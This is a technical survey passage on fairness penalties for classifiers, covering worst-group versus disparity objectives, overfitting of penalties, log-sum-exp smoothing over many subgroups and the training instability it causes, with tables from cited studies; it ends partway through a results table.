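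Minimising the worst-group loss and minimising the worst disparity can favour different classifiers. Suppose half the people in each of two groups have positive labels, and the classifier is wrong about 20% of each group. In the first group, all the errors are wrong acceptances, so it accepts 70% of the group. In the second, they are all wrong rejections, so it accepts 30%. If the loss is the error rate, Group DRO does not prioritise either group, although their acceptance rates differ by 40 percentage points and their false positive rates are 40% and 0%. Conversely, a classifier that rejects everybody has no disparity but a high worst-group loss.

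In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) minimised worst-group loss on chest X-rays. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a condition gets a higher score than one without it. Compared with ordinary training, the average AUC over five conditions rose from 0.816 to 0.840 for men and from 0.781 to 0.840 for women. Yet the typical gap between the sexes on a single condition barely changed, from 0.047 to 0.049, because the gaps favoured men on some conditions and women on others. The test set had only 234 images, so these figures are rough.

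A more recent comparison favours penalising disparities directly. Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, trained networks on 3,300 eye scans and 82,282 chest X-rays. In each batch of 64 images, their method selects, across age, race and sex, the group with the lowest average score among patients who have the condition and the group with the highest among patients who don't. The penalty then pushes the scores of the first group's lowest-scoring ill patients above those of healthy patients in the batch, and the scores of the second group's highest-scoring healthy patients below those of ill patients.

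They divided the lowest true positive rate of any group by the highest, did the same for false positive rates, and defined disparity as 1 minus the average of the two ratios.

| | Eye scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity, ordinary training | 0.354 | about 0.25 |
| Disparity, Group DRO | 0.323 | 0.163 |
| Disparity, worst-group penalty | 0.226 | 0.127 |
| Loss of AUC from the penalty | 0.006 | 0.007 |

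The advantage over Group DRO is clear on the eye scans. On the X-rays it is smaller than the standard error of 0.051 that Kurian and colleagues report for Group DRO, so it could be chance. All the groups were marginal groups, such as women or people over 60, so the test does not show whether the method protects intersections of these groups. Choosing the worst group in each batch is also noisy. Each of the three X-ray conditions affects 20% to 25% of the images, so a batch has only about 13 to 16 ill patients across all the age and race groups.

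### How the penalty can switch itself off

A network with enough parameters can memorise its training data and classify every example correctly. It then makes no false positives or false negatives in any subgroup, so every disparity in error rates on the training data is zero. The penalty is therefore zero for any value of λ, even if the network makes many more errors for some subgroups than others on new data.

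Even a perfect classifier accepts groups at different rates when their shares of positive labels differ, so a penalty on differences in those rates doesn't vanish.

In a chest X-ray study, Cherepanova and colleagues found early evidence that penalising a disparity during training can fail to reduce disparity on new data. They penalised the gap between men and women in prediction loss, error rates or acceptance rates. On the training data, the average AUC gap was at most 0.004 with or without a penalty. On the 234 test images, it was 0.047 with ordinary training, 0.087 with the error-rate penalty and 0.076 with the acceptance-rate penalty. The loss penalty reduced it to 0.028 but worsened disparities between age groups.

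The test set is too small to conclude from these results that penalties make networks less fair. On a validation set of about 44,700 images, all four gaps were between 0.005 and 0.011, so the safer conclusion is that the penalties made little difference. Computing the penalty from held-out images did not reliably help either, since a network can overfit to those as well.

Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, linked the failure to network size. They studied MinDiff, a penalty in Google's TensorFlow toolkit that reduces the difference between two groups' scores among people with positive labels. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 6% of the blond people were men, and ordinary networks missed blond men far more often than blond women. In a large network, the prediction loss and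 the gap between the groups on the training data both reached zero after about 20,000 steps, and MinDiff had no further effect.

They then tried several ways to stop networks from memorising the data:

- Early stopping ends training once the loss on held-out data starts to rise.
- Weight decay penalises large parameters.
- Flooding replaces the prediction loss with |loss − b| + b, so training pushes the loss back up whenever it falls below a chosen level b.

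To compare the results on equal terms, they gave men and women separate thresholds that kept the gap in missed cases within 10 percentage points, and measured the overall error. The table shows the results for one of their narrow networks and their widest, with λ = 1.5 wherever they used MinDiff.

| | Narrow network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|
| Gap before adjusting thresholds, no penalty | 48.8 points | 42.5 points |
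| Gap before adjusting thresholds, MinDiff | 37.1 points | 41.6 points |
| Error after adjusting, no penalty | 5.92% | 5.76% |
| Error after adjusting, MinDiff | 6.36% | 6.07% |
| Error after adjusting, MinDiff and weight decay of 0.001 | 5.82% | 5.08% |
| Error after adjusting, MinDiff and early stopping | 6.37% | 4.70% |
| Error after adjusting, MinDiff and flooding at b = 0.1 | 6.30% | 4.67% |

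MinDiff reduced the gap in the narrow network but barely changed it in the wide one. With early stopping or flooding, the wide network performed best. Part of that gain may come from these remedies alone, because early stopping can also improve a network trained without a penalty. The best remedy also varied. Flooding helped little on a second dataset of bird photographs, and a weight decay of 0.1 raised the wide network's error to 6.57%.

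The table also shows that MinDiff alone was no better than adjusting the thresholds of an unpenalised network. But separate thresholds require data on each person's sex at the time of the decision, which may be unavailable or illegal to use.

Group DRO has a similar weakness, because every group's loss approaches zero when a network memorises its training data. According to Veldanda and colleagues, Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO failed in this situation and added weight decay and early stopping to fix it.

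Penalties that stay active can also overfit by closing the gap for people in the training data but not for new people. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, tested ordinary training and three fairness penalties on COMPAS, measuring the gap between men's and women's average scores. In every case the gap was larger on new data than on the training data, especially when training data was scarce. Some penalties doubled the discrepancy between these two gaps compared with ordinary training. That does not necessarily make the network less fair, because a penalty can increase the discrepancy just by lowering the gap on the training data.

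Laakom and colleagues also prove a bound on the discrepancy. It gets tighter the less the trained network depends on the particular people it was trained on, and it contains the factor

1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2)

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two groups. For 1,000 people split evenly, this is about 0.004. If one group has only 20 members, it is about 0.046, so the bound is roughly twelve times looser for the same degree of dependence.

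Some of the improvement carries over to intersections. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* tested two penalties on COMPAS, using about 5,000 people for training. Both brought the predicted reoffending rates of subgroups defined by gender and ethnicity closer together at each age. The effect was visible on new people, but clearer on the training data.

Another remedy is to train only a small part of the model with the penalty. In *FRAPPÉ*, Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023) first train a network without any penalty and freeze it. They then train a small second model whose output is added to the network's score. The second model's loss combines the fairness penalty with a term that keeps the corrected scores close to the originals. For simple models such as logistic regression, they prove that a suitable version of this loss has the same solution as penalising the whole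 model. In their experiments with neural networks, the two approaches also had similar trade-offs between fairness and error when every training example had a group label. When few examples had one, the two-stage method could do much better, probably because a small correction has less capacity to memorise them.

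## What changes when a softmax replaces the maximum

A smooth substitute for the maximum can damp the swings in training described earlier. The usual choice is log-sum-exp. For K subgroups with disparities d₁ to d_K, it is

LSE = T × log(exp(d₁/T) + … + exp(d_K/T))

where log is the natural logarithm and T, the temperature, is a positive number that the designer chooses. When T is small, the exponentials magnify the differences between disparities so much that the largest one dominates the sum. The logarithm then undoes the exponential, leaving roughly the largest disparity. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, cite a use of this smoothing in optimisation from 1972.

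### How far it can be from the maximum

Let m be the largest disparity. The sum includes exp(m/T) and its other terms are positive, so LSE is at least m. None of the K terms exceeds exp(m/T), so the sum is at most K × exp(m/T). Taking logarithms and multiplying by T gives

m ≤ LSE ≤ m + T × log K

LSE reaches the upper limit when all the disparities are equal.

These limits also show how much a designer can lose by minimising the smooth penalty instead of the hard one. If a network minimises prediction loss + λ × LSE, its prediction loss plus λ times its largest disparity is at most λ × T × log K above the lowest value any network could achieve.

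Li and colleagues divide the sum by the number of terms before taking the logarithm, which subtracts T × log K from the result. The value then lies between the average and the maximum, approaching the average at high temperatures and the maximum at low ones. For a fixed list of subgroups, T × log K is constant, so subtracting it has no effect on training.

### The gradient is a weighted average

To differentiate LSE with respect to one of the network's parameters, apply the chain rule to the logarithm and then to each exponential. The factor T in front cancels the 1/T from the exponents, leaving

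slope of LSE = q₁ × (slope of d₁) + … + q_K × (slope of d_K)

where q_i = exp(d_i/T) / (exp(d₁/T) + … + exp(d_K/T))

These q_i are the softmax weights, which are positive and add up to 1. A hard maximum puts all the weight on the worst subgroup, whereas a softmax spreads it across all the subgroups and adjusts it gradually as their disparities change.

The earlier example with subgroups A and B shows the effect. Their gaps were 0.20 − x and 0.10 + x, and a hard maximum left x swinging between 0.04 and 0.06. With a softmax at T = 0.05 and the same step size of 0.02, the steps shrink as the gaps approach each other:

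| Step | x | Gap for A | Gap for B | Weight on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.185 | 0.115 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.173 | 0.127 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.036 | 0.164 | 0.136 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.159 | 0.141 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.155 | 0.145 | 0.55 |

Training now settles at x = 0.05, where both gaps are 0.15. The swings would return at temperatures below 0.01, a problem the next section covers.

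Log-sum-exp smooths the maximum but not the absolute value inside each disparity, so a subgroup's correction still reverses abruptly when its acceptance rate crosses the overall rate. One solution is to enter each subgroup twice, once with its signed gap and once with the sign reversed. When the gap is zero, the two entries have equal weight and cancel. Doubling the number of terms raises the upper limit to m + T × log(2K). *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* instead replaces the absolute value with √(gap² + ε²), where ε is a small constant.

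### Four gaps at three temperatures

Suppose four subgroups have gaps of 0.20, 0.18, 0.05 and 0.02.

| Temperature | Softmax weights | LSE | LSE − T log K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29, 0.28, 0.22, 0.21 | 0.812 | 0.119 |
| 0.05 | 0.57, 0.38, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.228 | 0.159 |
| 0.005 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.200 | 0.193 |

At T = 0.5 the penalty weights the four subgroups almost equally, although one gap is ten times another. LSE is four times the largest gap, so reporting it as a disparity would be misleading. At T = 0.05 the two badly treated subgroups share nearly all the weight. At T = 0.005 the penalty is almost a hard maximum, even though the second gap is only two percentage points below the first.

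The temperature T has the same units as the disparities, so a T of 0.05 means five percentage points. A disparity that exceeds another by T gets about 2.7 times as much weight, rising to about 148 times if the difference is 5T.

Only the differences between gaps affect the weights, so if all four gaps fell by 0.02, the weights would stay the same. In the earlier example of one gap of 0.20 and 99 gaps of 0.02, a squared penalty gave the worst subgroup 9% of the weight. A softmax gives it 6% at T = 0.1, 27% at T = 0.05 and 99% at T = 0.02.

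### An auditor rewarded for spreading its weight

Log-sum-exp also has a meaning in terms of the game between a learner and an auditor. Suppose the auditor chooses weights q₁ to q_K that add up to 1, and its payoff is the weighted average of the disparities. Its best choice is to put all the weight on the worst subgroup. Now add a bonus for spreading the weight:

payoff = (q₁d₁ + … + q_Kd_K) + T × H

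H = −(q₁ log q₁ + … + q_K log q_K)

H is the entropy of the weights. It is 0 when one subgroup has all the weight and log K when all subgroups have equal weight.

The auditor's best weights are now the softmax weights, and its best payoff is LSE. At the best choice, moving a tiny amount of weight from one subgroup to another cannot change the payoff. This requires d_i − T × log q_i to be the same number for every subgroup, so q_i must be proportional to exp(d_i/T). Substituting the softmax weights shows that this number is LSE. The payoff is the average of d_i − T × log q_i under the weights, so it is also LSE. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) give a full proof of this standard result in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*.

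For the four gaps at T = 0.05, the auditor's options compare as follows:

| Weights | Average gap | Bonus | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the worst subgroup | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Equal | 0.113 | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Softmax | 0.185 | 0.043 | 0.228 |

Panaganti and colleagues provide some evidence that spreading the weight helps, though for worst-group loss rather than disparity. They trained language models on maths problems while an adversary increased the weight of groups the model did badly on. With ordinary training, the model solved 33.9% of problems in its worst group on the first try. This rose to 37.7% with an adversary whose weight narrowed to about 12 groups, and to 39.6% with one that kept its weight spread over about 24. The broader adversary also averaged its loss estimates over time, which may account for some of the gain.

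The bonus can also favour weights other than equal ones. Li and colleagues describe a version for groups that multiplies each exponential by the group's size. When the groups don't overlap, this amounts to penalising the auditor for choosing weights that depart from the groups' shares of the population. They apply it to prediction losses, but the same formula works for disparities. It favours large groups much less than the usual size weight does.

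One of the earlier subgroups has 2% of applicants and a 30-point gap, and the other has 40% of applicants and a 2-point gap. The usual size weighting multiplies each gap by the subgroup's share of applicants, which ranks the larger subgroup first. If the share multiplies exp(gap/T) in the softmax instead, the smaller subgroup gets 93% of the weight at T = 0.05. This is equivalent to adding T × log(share) to each gap, so size matters less as the temperature falls.

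### How a long list dilutes the worst subgroup

A temperature that works for four subgroups can fail for a thousand. If one subgroup's gap is Δ above all the others, and the others are equal, its weight is

1 / (1 + (K − 1) × exp(−Δ/T))

The table shows this weight for a lead of 0.1, and the temperature at which the worst subgroup has half the weight. The last row is for the number of conjunctions in the health insurance data described earlier.

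| Subgroups | T = 0.05 | T = 0.02 | T = 0.01 | T for half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.091 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.014 |
| 56 million | 0.0000001 | 0.000003 | 0.0004 | 0.006 |

If one of 1,000 subgroups is treated ten percentage points worse than all the others, 87% of the correction at T = 0.02 goes to the others. The temperature T therefore has to fall as the number of subgroups, K, grows. To keep half the weight on the worst subgroup, T must equal Δ / log(K − 1), where Δ is the gap between that subgroup and the others. This value falls slowly, and going from four subgroups to 56 million lowers it by a factor of about 16.

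No pattern of disparities avoids this. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that no item's softmax weight can exceed

(1/K) × exp(spread / T)

where the spread is the difference between the largest and smallest inputs. Disparities lie between 0 and 1, so their spread can't grow without limit, and at a fixed temperature every weight shrinks towards zero as K increases. Veličković and colleagues were studying attention, the part of a language model that uses a softmax to pick out relevant words. They trained a small network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. On larger sets, its weights spread out until they were nearly equal. Their suggested remedy is to adapt the temperature, which they call an ad hoc fix.

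Size weights also require a lower temperature. The two subgroups in the earlier comparison had size-weighted disparities of 0.006 and 0.008. The difference of 0.002 is a fiftieth of the lead in the table, so the temperature would have to be 50 times lower to separate them as sharply. A designer who adds size weights but keeps the old temperature will get something close to a plain average. In some experiments on prediction losses, Li and colleagues tried temperatures from 10 down to 0.005 and kept the one that gave the fairest results on held-out data without reducing average performance.

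Near-duplicate subgroups also affect a softmax, though not a maximum. Suppose one subgroup has a gap of 0.20, and ten conjunctions that select almost the same people as one another each have a gap of 0.18. At T = 0.05, the ten conjunctions together get 87% of the weight. Adding a protected attribute that nearly everyone shares can create many such near-duplicates and so change which people training helps most.

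### When the list is too long to compute

Computing the gradient of a hard maximum requires only the worst subgroup, which an auditor can find without scoring all the others. With log-sum-exp, every subgroup's disparity must be computed at every step. Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues (2025) note in *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* that estimating the gradient from a random sample of the terms generally makes it biased.

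The bias can be large. In the example with 1,000 subgroups, one gap is 0.1 above the rest and T = 0.02. If each training step uses a random 100 subgroups, nine samples in ten leave out the worst one. When a sample includes it, its weight is 0.60, so its average weight over all steps is 0.06, compared with 0.13 when every step uses all 1,000 subgroups. At T = 0.01 the average is 0.10 instead of 0.96.

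Gladin and colleagues replace LSE with a similar function that allows unbiased sampling. At T = 1 it is the smallest value, over all numbers α, of

α − 1 + (1/ρ) × (log(1 + ρ × exp(d₁ − α)) + … + log(1 + ρ × exp(d_K − α)))

Training adjusts α along with the network's parameters. Each subgroup now has its own term in a sum, so a random sample of terms, scaled up to the full number, gives a gradient that is correct on average. The result is never above log-sum-exp (LSE) and at most ρ below it, where the designer sets ρ between 0 and 1. For other temperatures T, dividing the disparities by T first and multiplying the result by T makes the error at most ρT. The experiments with this method covered other uses of log-sum-exp, not subgroup fairness. Sampling would still miss a rare subgroup with a large disparity at most steps, so that subgroup would affect training infrequently but strongly.

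### Why no other smoothing does much better

*An Elementary Proof of the Near Optimality of LogSumExp Smoothing* (Samakhoana and Grimmer, 2025) shows that replacing the exponential with another formula could do little to reduce the dilution.

Samakhoana and Grimmer measure smoothness by how fast the weights can change. Under log-sum-exp (LSE), if no disparity changes by more than c, the absolute changes in the weights add up to at most c/T. LSE can exceed the maximum by up to T × log K. They prove that any equally smooth convex function that never falls below the maximum must exceed it somewhere by at least about 0.81 × T × log K when K is large. With 1,000 subgroups and T = 0.01, LSE can be 0.069 too high, and any such function must be at least about 0.056 too high somewhere.

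The proof considers cases where j subgroups tie far above the rest, so the smoothing must give each of them a weight of about 1/j. As more subgroups join the tie, weight must move to them from those already tied. Because the weights can change only at a limited rate, the smoothed function must rise further above the maximum as this happens. Each time the number of tied subgroups grows by a factor of about 3.5, the error must grow by about T. The number of such steps between 1 and K is proportional to log K, so the error is too.

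This means no equally smooth formula can keep its error fixed as the number of subgroups, K, grows. For every K, some formula has a smaller largest error than log-sum-exp, but the reduction is at most about a fifth. For two or three subgroups, the best smoothing replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. With three subgroups, its largest error is 0.89T, compared with 1.10T for log-sum-exp.

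Penalising the squared weights, a method known as sparsemax, only appears to solve the dilution problem for longer lists. Sparsemax can give a subgroup a weight of exactly zero. If the auditor's payoff is the weighted average disparity minus T/2 times the sum of the squared weights, the four gaps above get weights of 0.70, 0.30, 0 and 0 at T = 0.05. At the same temperature, a subgroup whose disparity is 0.1 above that of each of 999 others gets all the weight.

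Sparsemax weights can change sharply when many subgroups are nearly tied. Suppose 1,000 subgroups have equal gaps, then half of the gaps rise by 0.005 percentage points and the other half fall by as much. Sparsemax at T = 0.05 doubles the weights of the first half and cuts the others to zero, while a softmax at the same temperature changes each weight by about 0.1% of its value. Making sparsemax as smooth as log-sum-exp would require multiplying its temperature by about K, which would bring the dilution back.

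The answer depends on how smoothness is measured. Epasto (2020) finds in *Optimal Approximation* that the ordinary softmax is optimal for one pair of measures of error and smoothness, and that a piecewise linear version is optimal for another. Samakhoana and Grimmer also point out that if smoothness is measured by the square root of the sum of squared changes, some smoothings keep the error below a constant for any K. This helps less when subgroups overlap, because one training step can shift thousands of their rates at once, which makes the sum of squares large.

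Their result also limits how much smoothing can speed up training. For convex problems, which have no misleading local minima, the guaranteed number of steps for methods based on smoothing must grow at least as fast as √(log K). Going from four subgroups to 56 million would multiply that minimum by only about 3.6. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so no such guarantee applies.

### A softmax over patients instead of groups

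The medical-imaging penalty of Kurian and colleagues also uses log-sum-exp, but in a different place. Its choice of the worst groups in each batch is a hard one, and it applies the smoothing only to individual patients. For the group whose ill patients have the lowest average score, it computes

margin = log(sum over all healthy patients of exp(s)) + log(sum over ill patients in the group of exp(−s))

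where s is a patient's raw score before the network converts it to a probability. The temperature is 1. The formula approximates the highest score of any healthy patient minus the lowest score of any ill patient in the group. The penalty equals the margin when it is positive and is zero otherwise. A mirror-image term covers the group whose healthy patients have the highest average score.

The smoothing lets every low-scoring ill patient in the chosen group affect training, not just the lowest. Kurian and colleagues argue that this also helps intersections, because such patients may belong to several badly treated groups, but they did not test this claim because they measured disparities only for marginal groups. The choice of group is still hard, so the correction can still jump from one group to another between batches.

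Kurian and colleagues do not divide the sums by the number of patients, so the margin grows with the size of the batch. A batch of 64 eye scans contains about 33 patients with glaucoma and 31 without. Suppose 16 of the ill patients belong to the chosen group, and every ill patient has one score and every healthy patient another. The margin is then

healthy score − ill score + log 31 + log 16 = healthy score − ill score + 6.2

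The aim is for ill patients to score higher than healthy ones, but the penalty switches off only when they score 6.2 higher, which corresponds to predicted probabilities of about 96% and 4%. If the group had only four ill patients in the batch, a lead of 4.8 would be enough. The penalty therefore requires a larger lead in groups with more patients. Dividing each sum by its number of terms would remove this effect. It would change the point at which the penalty switches off, but not the gradient while the penalty is active.

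On the eye scans, the penalty gave a disparity of 0.226, the lowest of the six fairness methods that Kurian and colleagues compared. The method with the next-lowest disparity, 0.252, suppresses demographic information inside the network, but it lowered AUC by 0.061, about ten times as much as the penalty did.

Either half of the penalty alone achieved most of the reduction. The disparity on the eye scans was 0.255 with only the term for ill patients and 0.248 with only the term for healthy ones, with standard errors of about 0.02 to 0.03. Kurian and colleagues did not compare log-sum-exp with a hard minimum and maximum over patients, so it is unknown how much the smoothing contributed.

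## Why softmax training becomes unstable, and the remedies

A low temperature keeps the penalty focused on the worst-treated subgroup but makes training less stable. The instability has several causes, and a remedy for one often doesn't fix another.

### A low temperature requires small steps

Gradient descent works well only if the slope changes little over one step. The rate at which the slope changes is called curvature. For log-sum-exp, the slope with respect to a network parameter x is a weighted average,

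s̄ = q₁s₁ + … + q_Ks_K

where q_i is the softmax weight of subgroup i and s_i is the slope of its gap. As x rises, each weight changes at the rate

q_i × (s_i − s̄) / T

so weight moves towards the subgroups whose gaps are growing fastest. Multiplying each of these rates by s_i and adding them up gives the effect of the shifting weights on the slope. The individual slopes may also change, so in total

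curvature = (1/T) × variance of the slopes + average curvature of the gaps

where the variance and the average both use the softmax weights. The 1/T in the first term makes the curvature grow as the temperature falls.

In the earlier example with subgroups A and B, A's gap has a slope of −1 and B's has a slope of +1. When the two gaps are equal, the weights are equal too, so the average slope is 0, the variance of the slopes is 1 and the curvature is 1/T. Near this tie, each training step multiplies x's distance from the tie by 1 − (step size)/T. With a step size of 0.02 and T = 0.05, the factor is 0.6, so x closes 40% of the distance at every step. At T = 0.01 the factor is −1, and x jumps to the same distance on the other side of the tie. At T = 0.005, x ends up alternating between about 0.040 and 0.060, almost exactly as it did under the hard maximum.

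With a penalty weight of λ, and ignoring all other sources of curvature, training settles only if

step size × λ × variance / T < 2

Halving the temperature therefore halves the largest safe step.

The variance is zero when one subgroup has all the weight, so the problem arises only when two or more subgroups are nearly tied. But a penalty on the largest gap tends to produce ties, because it shrinks that gap until another subgroup's gap is just as large. A network can therefore train smoothly for a long time and start to swing only when such a tie forms. The swings are worst when reducing one subgroup's gap widens the other's. Subgroups that share most of their members have similar slopes, so ties between them cause little trouble.

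Developers of language models face a similar problem. In *SoftmaxGRPO*, Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026) train a model that writes several answers to each question, and they use a softmax over the answers' scores to decide which to reinforce. They advise setting tighter limits on how far each update can move the model when the temperature is lower.

### Small errors can change the worst subgroup

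The earlier example with four subgroups had gaps of 0.20, 0.18, 0.05 and 0.02. Suppose a measurement error of 0.03 raises the second gap from 0.18 to 0.21, which makes it the largest. The weight on that subgroup changes as follows:

| Temperature | Weight at a gap of 0.18 | Weight at a gap of 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.88 |

An error of e multiplies a subgroup's weight, relative to every other subgroup's, by exp(e/T). For an error of 0.03, that factor is 1.8 at T = 0.05 and 403 at T = 0.005. At the lower temperature, this error redirects nearly all of the correction to a different subgroup.

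Errors of this size are common. An acceptance rate near 50%, estimated from a sample of about 280 people, has a typical error of 0.03. In a batch with 16 members of the subgroup, the typical error is 0.125, which changes the relative weight by a factor of 12 even at T = 0.05.

The temperature T should therefore be no lower than the typical error in the gaps. But a long list of subgroups requires a low temperature, about 0.014 in the earlier example with 1,000 subgroups, and at that temperature an error of 0.03 changes relative weights by a factor of 8.5. No value of T meets both requirements, so a designer with a long list needs more accurate gap estimates or a shorter list. The next section covers how to tell real gaps from chance ones.

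### A penalty that rewards wider gaps

A different problem comes from the choice of formula. Instead of log-sum-exp, a programmer might penalise the softmax-weighted average of the gaps,

S = q₁d₁ + … + q_Kd_K

This formula also approaches the largest gap as T falls. *The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization* (2019) uses it as the smooth maximum in an example about equalising error rates, but notes that other smoothings might be better.

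The trouble is that the weights depend on the gaps. Raising gap d_i slightly has a direct effect on S, equal to q_i. It also shifts weight to subgroup i from all the others, which changes S by q_i × (d_i − S)/T. The slope of S with respect to d_i is therefore

q_i × (1 + (d_i − S)/T)

This is negative for any gap more than T below S, so training can lower the penalty by making that gap wider. For the four gaps at T = 0.05, S is 0.185 and the slopes are:

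| Gap | Slope of log-sum-exp | Slope of S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.04 |

If the third gap grows from 0.05 to 0.06, S falls from 0.1852 to 0.1847, even though no subgroup is better off. The average falls because the third subgroup gets more weight and the two worst-treated subgroups get less.

One solution is to freeze the softmax weights, treating them as constants when computing the slopes and updating them after each step. The slope for gap d_i is then q_i, the same as for log-sum-exp, so using log-sum-exp also avoids the problem. Machine-learning software differentiates the weights automatically unless the programmer marks them as constants, so it is easy to differentiate them by mistake.

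Freezing does not change the value of S, which remains a poor measure of progress. For example, narrowing the third gap from 0.05 to 0.04 would raise S slightly. A designer should track log-sum-exp or the largest gap instead.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* freezes part of its penalty for a similar reason. Its method, SAFER, mainly penalises the part of each gap above a threshold based on sampling error. The threshold depends on the network's predictions, so without freezing, training could lower the penalty by raising the threshold instead of closing the gap. With the threshold frozen at each step, the average threshold did not drift upward over the training runs.

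### Why small batches give biased weights

Softmax weights computed on a small batch are wrong on average, even if the measured gaps are right on average, because an upward error in a gap usually adds more to a small weight than an equal downward error removes.

Suppose two subgroups have true gaps of 0.20 and 0.10. At T = 0.02, the second should have a weight of 0.007. But if its measured gap is 0.20 in half of the batches, giving a weight of 0.50, and 0.00 in the other half, giving a weight of almost zero, its average weight is 0.25. Batches four times as large would halve the measurement error and lower the average weight to 0.04, still nearly six times too high.

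This problem is worse for very small subgroups. If a subgroup contains 1% of the population, 53% of random batches of 64 people include none of its members, and another 34% include exactly one. With one member, the subgroup's measured acceptance rate is either 0% or 100%, so if the overall rate is 50%, the measured gap is about 50 points even if the true gap is zero. At T = 0.05, the subgroup then gets about 400 times the weight of a subgroup with a true gap of 20 points, so it dominates those batches.

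When a batch contains no members of the subgroup, the subgroup's acceptance rate is zero divided by zero, and the resulting NaN can spread to every parameter in the network. Recording the gap as 0 prevents this, but the softmax still gives the absent subgroup some weight, which reduces the weight on the others without producing any correction. Leaving the absent subgroup out of the softmax sum gives its weight to the subgroups that are present. Neither method gives the right weights on average.

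Bias may not be the only problem. Hernandez and colleagues prove that when their softmax uses small groups of answers that can each receive one of three or more scores, the average update is generally not the gradient of any function, so training has no single quantity that it steadily lowers. Their proof concerns sampled answers, but weights from sampled people could have the same problem.

Gladin and colleagues tested the effect of batch size on a linear model of California house prices. They compared ordinary softmax weights with the substitute for log-sum-exp described earlier, which allows unbiased sampling. The two did about equally well with batches of 1,000, but the substitute usually did better with batches of 10 or 100. The experiment applied the softmax to prediction losses on 20,640 individual records, so it did not test fairness.

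### Numbers too large for the computer

Dividing by a small temperature can also produce exponentials too large to store. The limit in single precision, a common number format for training networks, is about exp(88.7). At T = 0.01 a gap of 0.89 exceeds it, and at T = 0.002 a gap of 0.18 is enough. The remedy is to subtract the largest gap m before taking exponentials:

LSE = m + T × log(exp((d₁ − m)/T) + … + exp((d_K − m)/T))

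The largest term is now 1 and the others lie between 0 and 1. The result and the weights stay the same because the subtraction divides every exponential by the same number. Standard log-sum-exp functions do this automatically.

Some methods drop the logarithm and minimise the plain sum of exponentials, because a random sample of its terms gives an unbiased estimate of the slope, but the slopes can be enormous. Gladin and colleagues compared this approach with their substitute on images of handwritten digits, a quarter of which had wrong labels. In one setting, the plain sum diverged within the first pass through the data at a step size of 0.001 and needed 0.0001, while their substitute trained well at 0.01. After 20 passes, the substitute had reduced the original log-sum-exp objective to about 0.50, compared with 0.81 for the plain sum. Here too, the softmax was over individual losses.

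### Few direct tests on disparities

Researchers have rarely tested a softmax over group disparities. Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023) come closest in *fairret* with their SmoothMax penalty, which applies log-sum-exp at a temperature of 1 to the groups' relative gaps, |group's rate / overall rate − 1|. They trained neural networks with it on four datasets, including bank marketing and census income. It reduced the largest relative gap in acceptance rates and in true positive rates with little loss of accuracy. A penalty based on the distance between the network's scores and the nearest fair set of scores clearly did better.

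This test shows little about instability. Dividing each gap by the overall rate has the same effect on the weights as using that rate as the temperature. If the overall acceptance rate is 50%, SmoothMax is equivalent to using T = 0.5, which gave the four subgroups in the earlier example almost equal weights. The experiments did not compare temperatures, and they covered several protected attributes but not their intersections.

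Other recent methods for multiple groups do not use a softmax over disparities. Kim and colleagues train the classifier against an adversary, SAFER averages over subgroups, and Kurian and colleagues select only the worst group. The remaining evidence about instability comes from related methods.

### FairDRO and its oscillating weights

The most detailed study is by Jung, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization*. Their method, FairDRO, aims to reduce the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups, measured separately for each true label and then averaged. They prove that for K groups

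√2 × SD ≤ largest gap ≤ √2 × K × SD

where SD is the standard deviation of the groups' error rates. Reducing the standard deviation to zero therefore removes the gap. The link is loose when there are many groups. If one of 1,000 subgroups has an error rate 20 points above all the others, the standard deviation is only 0.6 points.

FairDRO reduces the standard deviation by reweighting the groups' prediction losses:

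weight of group i = 1/K + √(r/K) × (loss of i − average loss) / (length of the vector of these differences)

where the designer chooses r. These are not softmax weights. They add up to 1, but they can be negative, in which case training deliberately worsens predictions for the group with the lowest loss.

The formula helps explain why the weights oscillated during training. For two groups, dividing by the length cancels the size of the difference between their losses, leaving weights of ½ + √r/2 and ½ − √r/2. The group with the higher loss gets the larger weight however small the difference, so the weights jump whenever the other group's loss becomes the higher one, as they do with a hard maximum.

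Jung and colleagues steadied the weights in two ways. They computed the group losses on all the training data instead of on batches, and they moved the weights only part of the way towards their new values each time:

new weight = (1 − η) × old weight + η × weight from the formula

The rate η fell steadily from 1 to 0 during training. The table shows the largest accuracy gap, in percentage points, on four tasks: predicting income (two gender groups), predicting reoffending (two racial groups), guessing age from photographs (four ethnic groups) and recognising toxic comments (five ethnic groups).

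| Method | Income | Reoffending | Age | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.83 | 14.51 | 19.42 | 12.24 |
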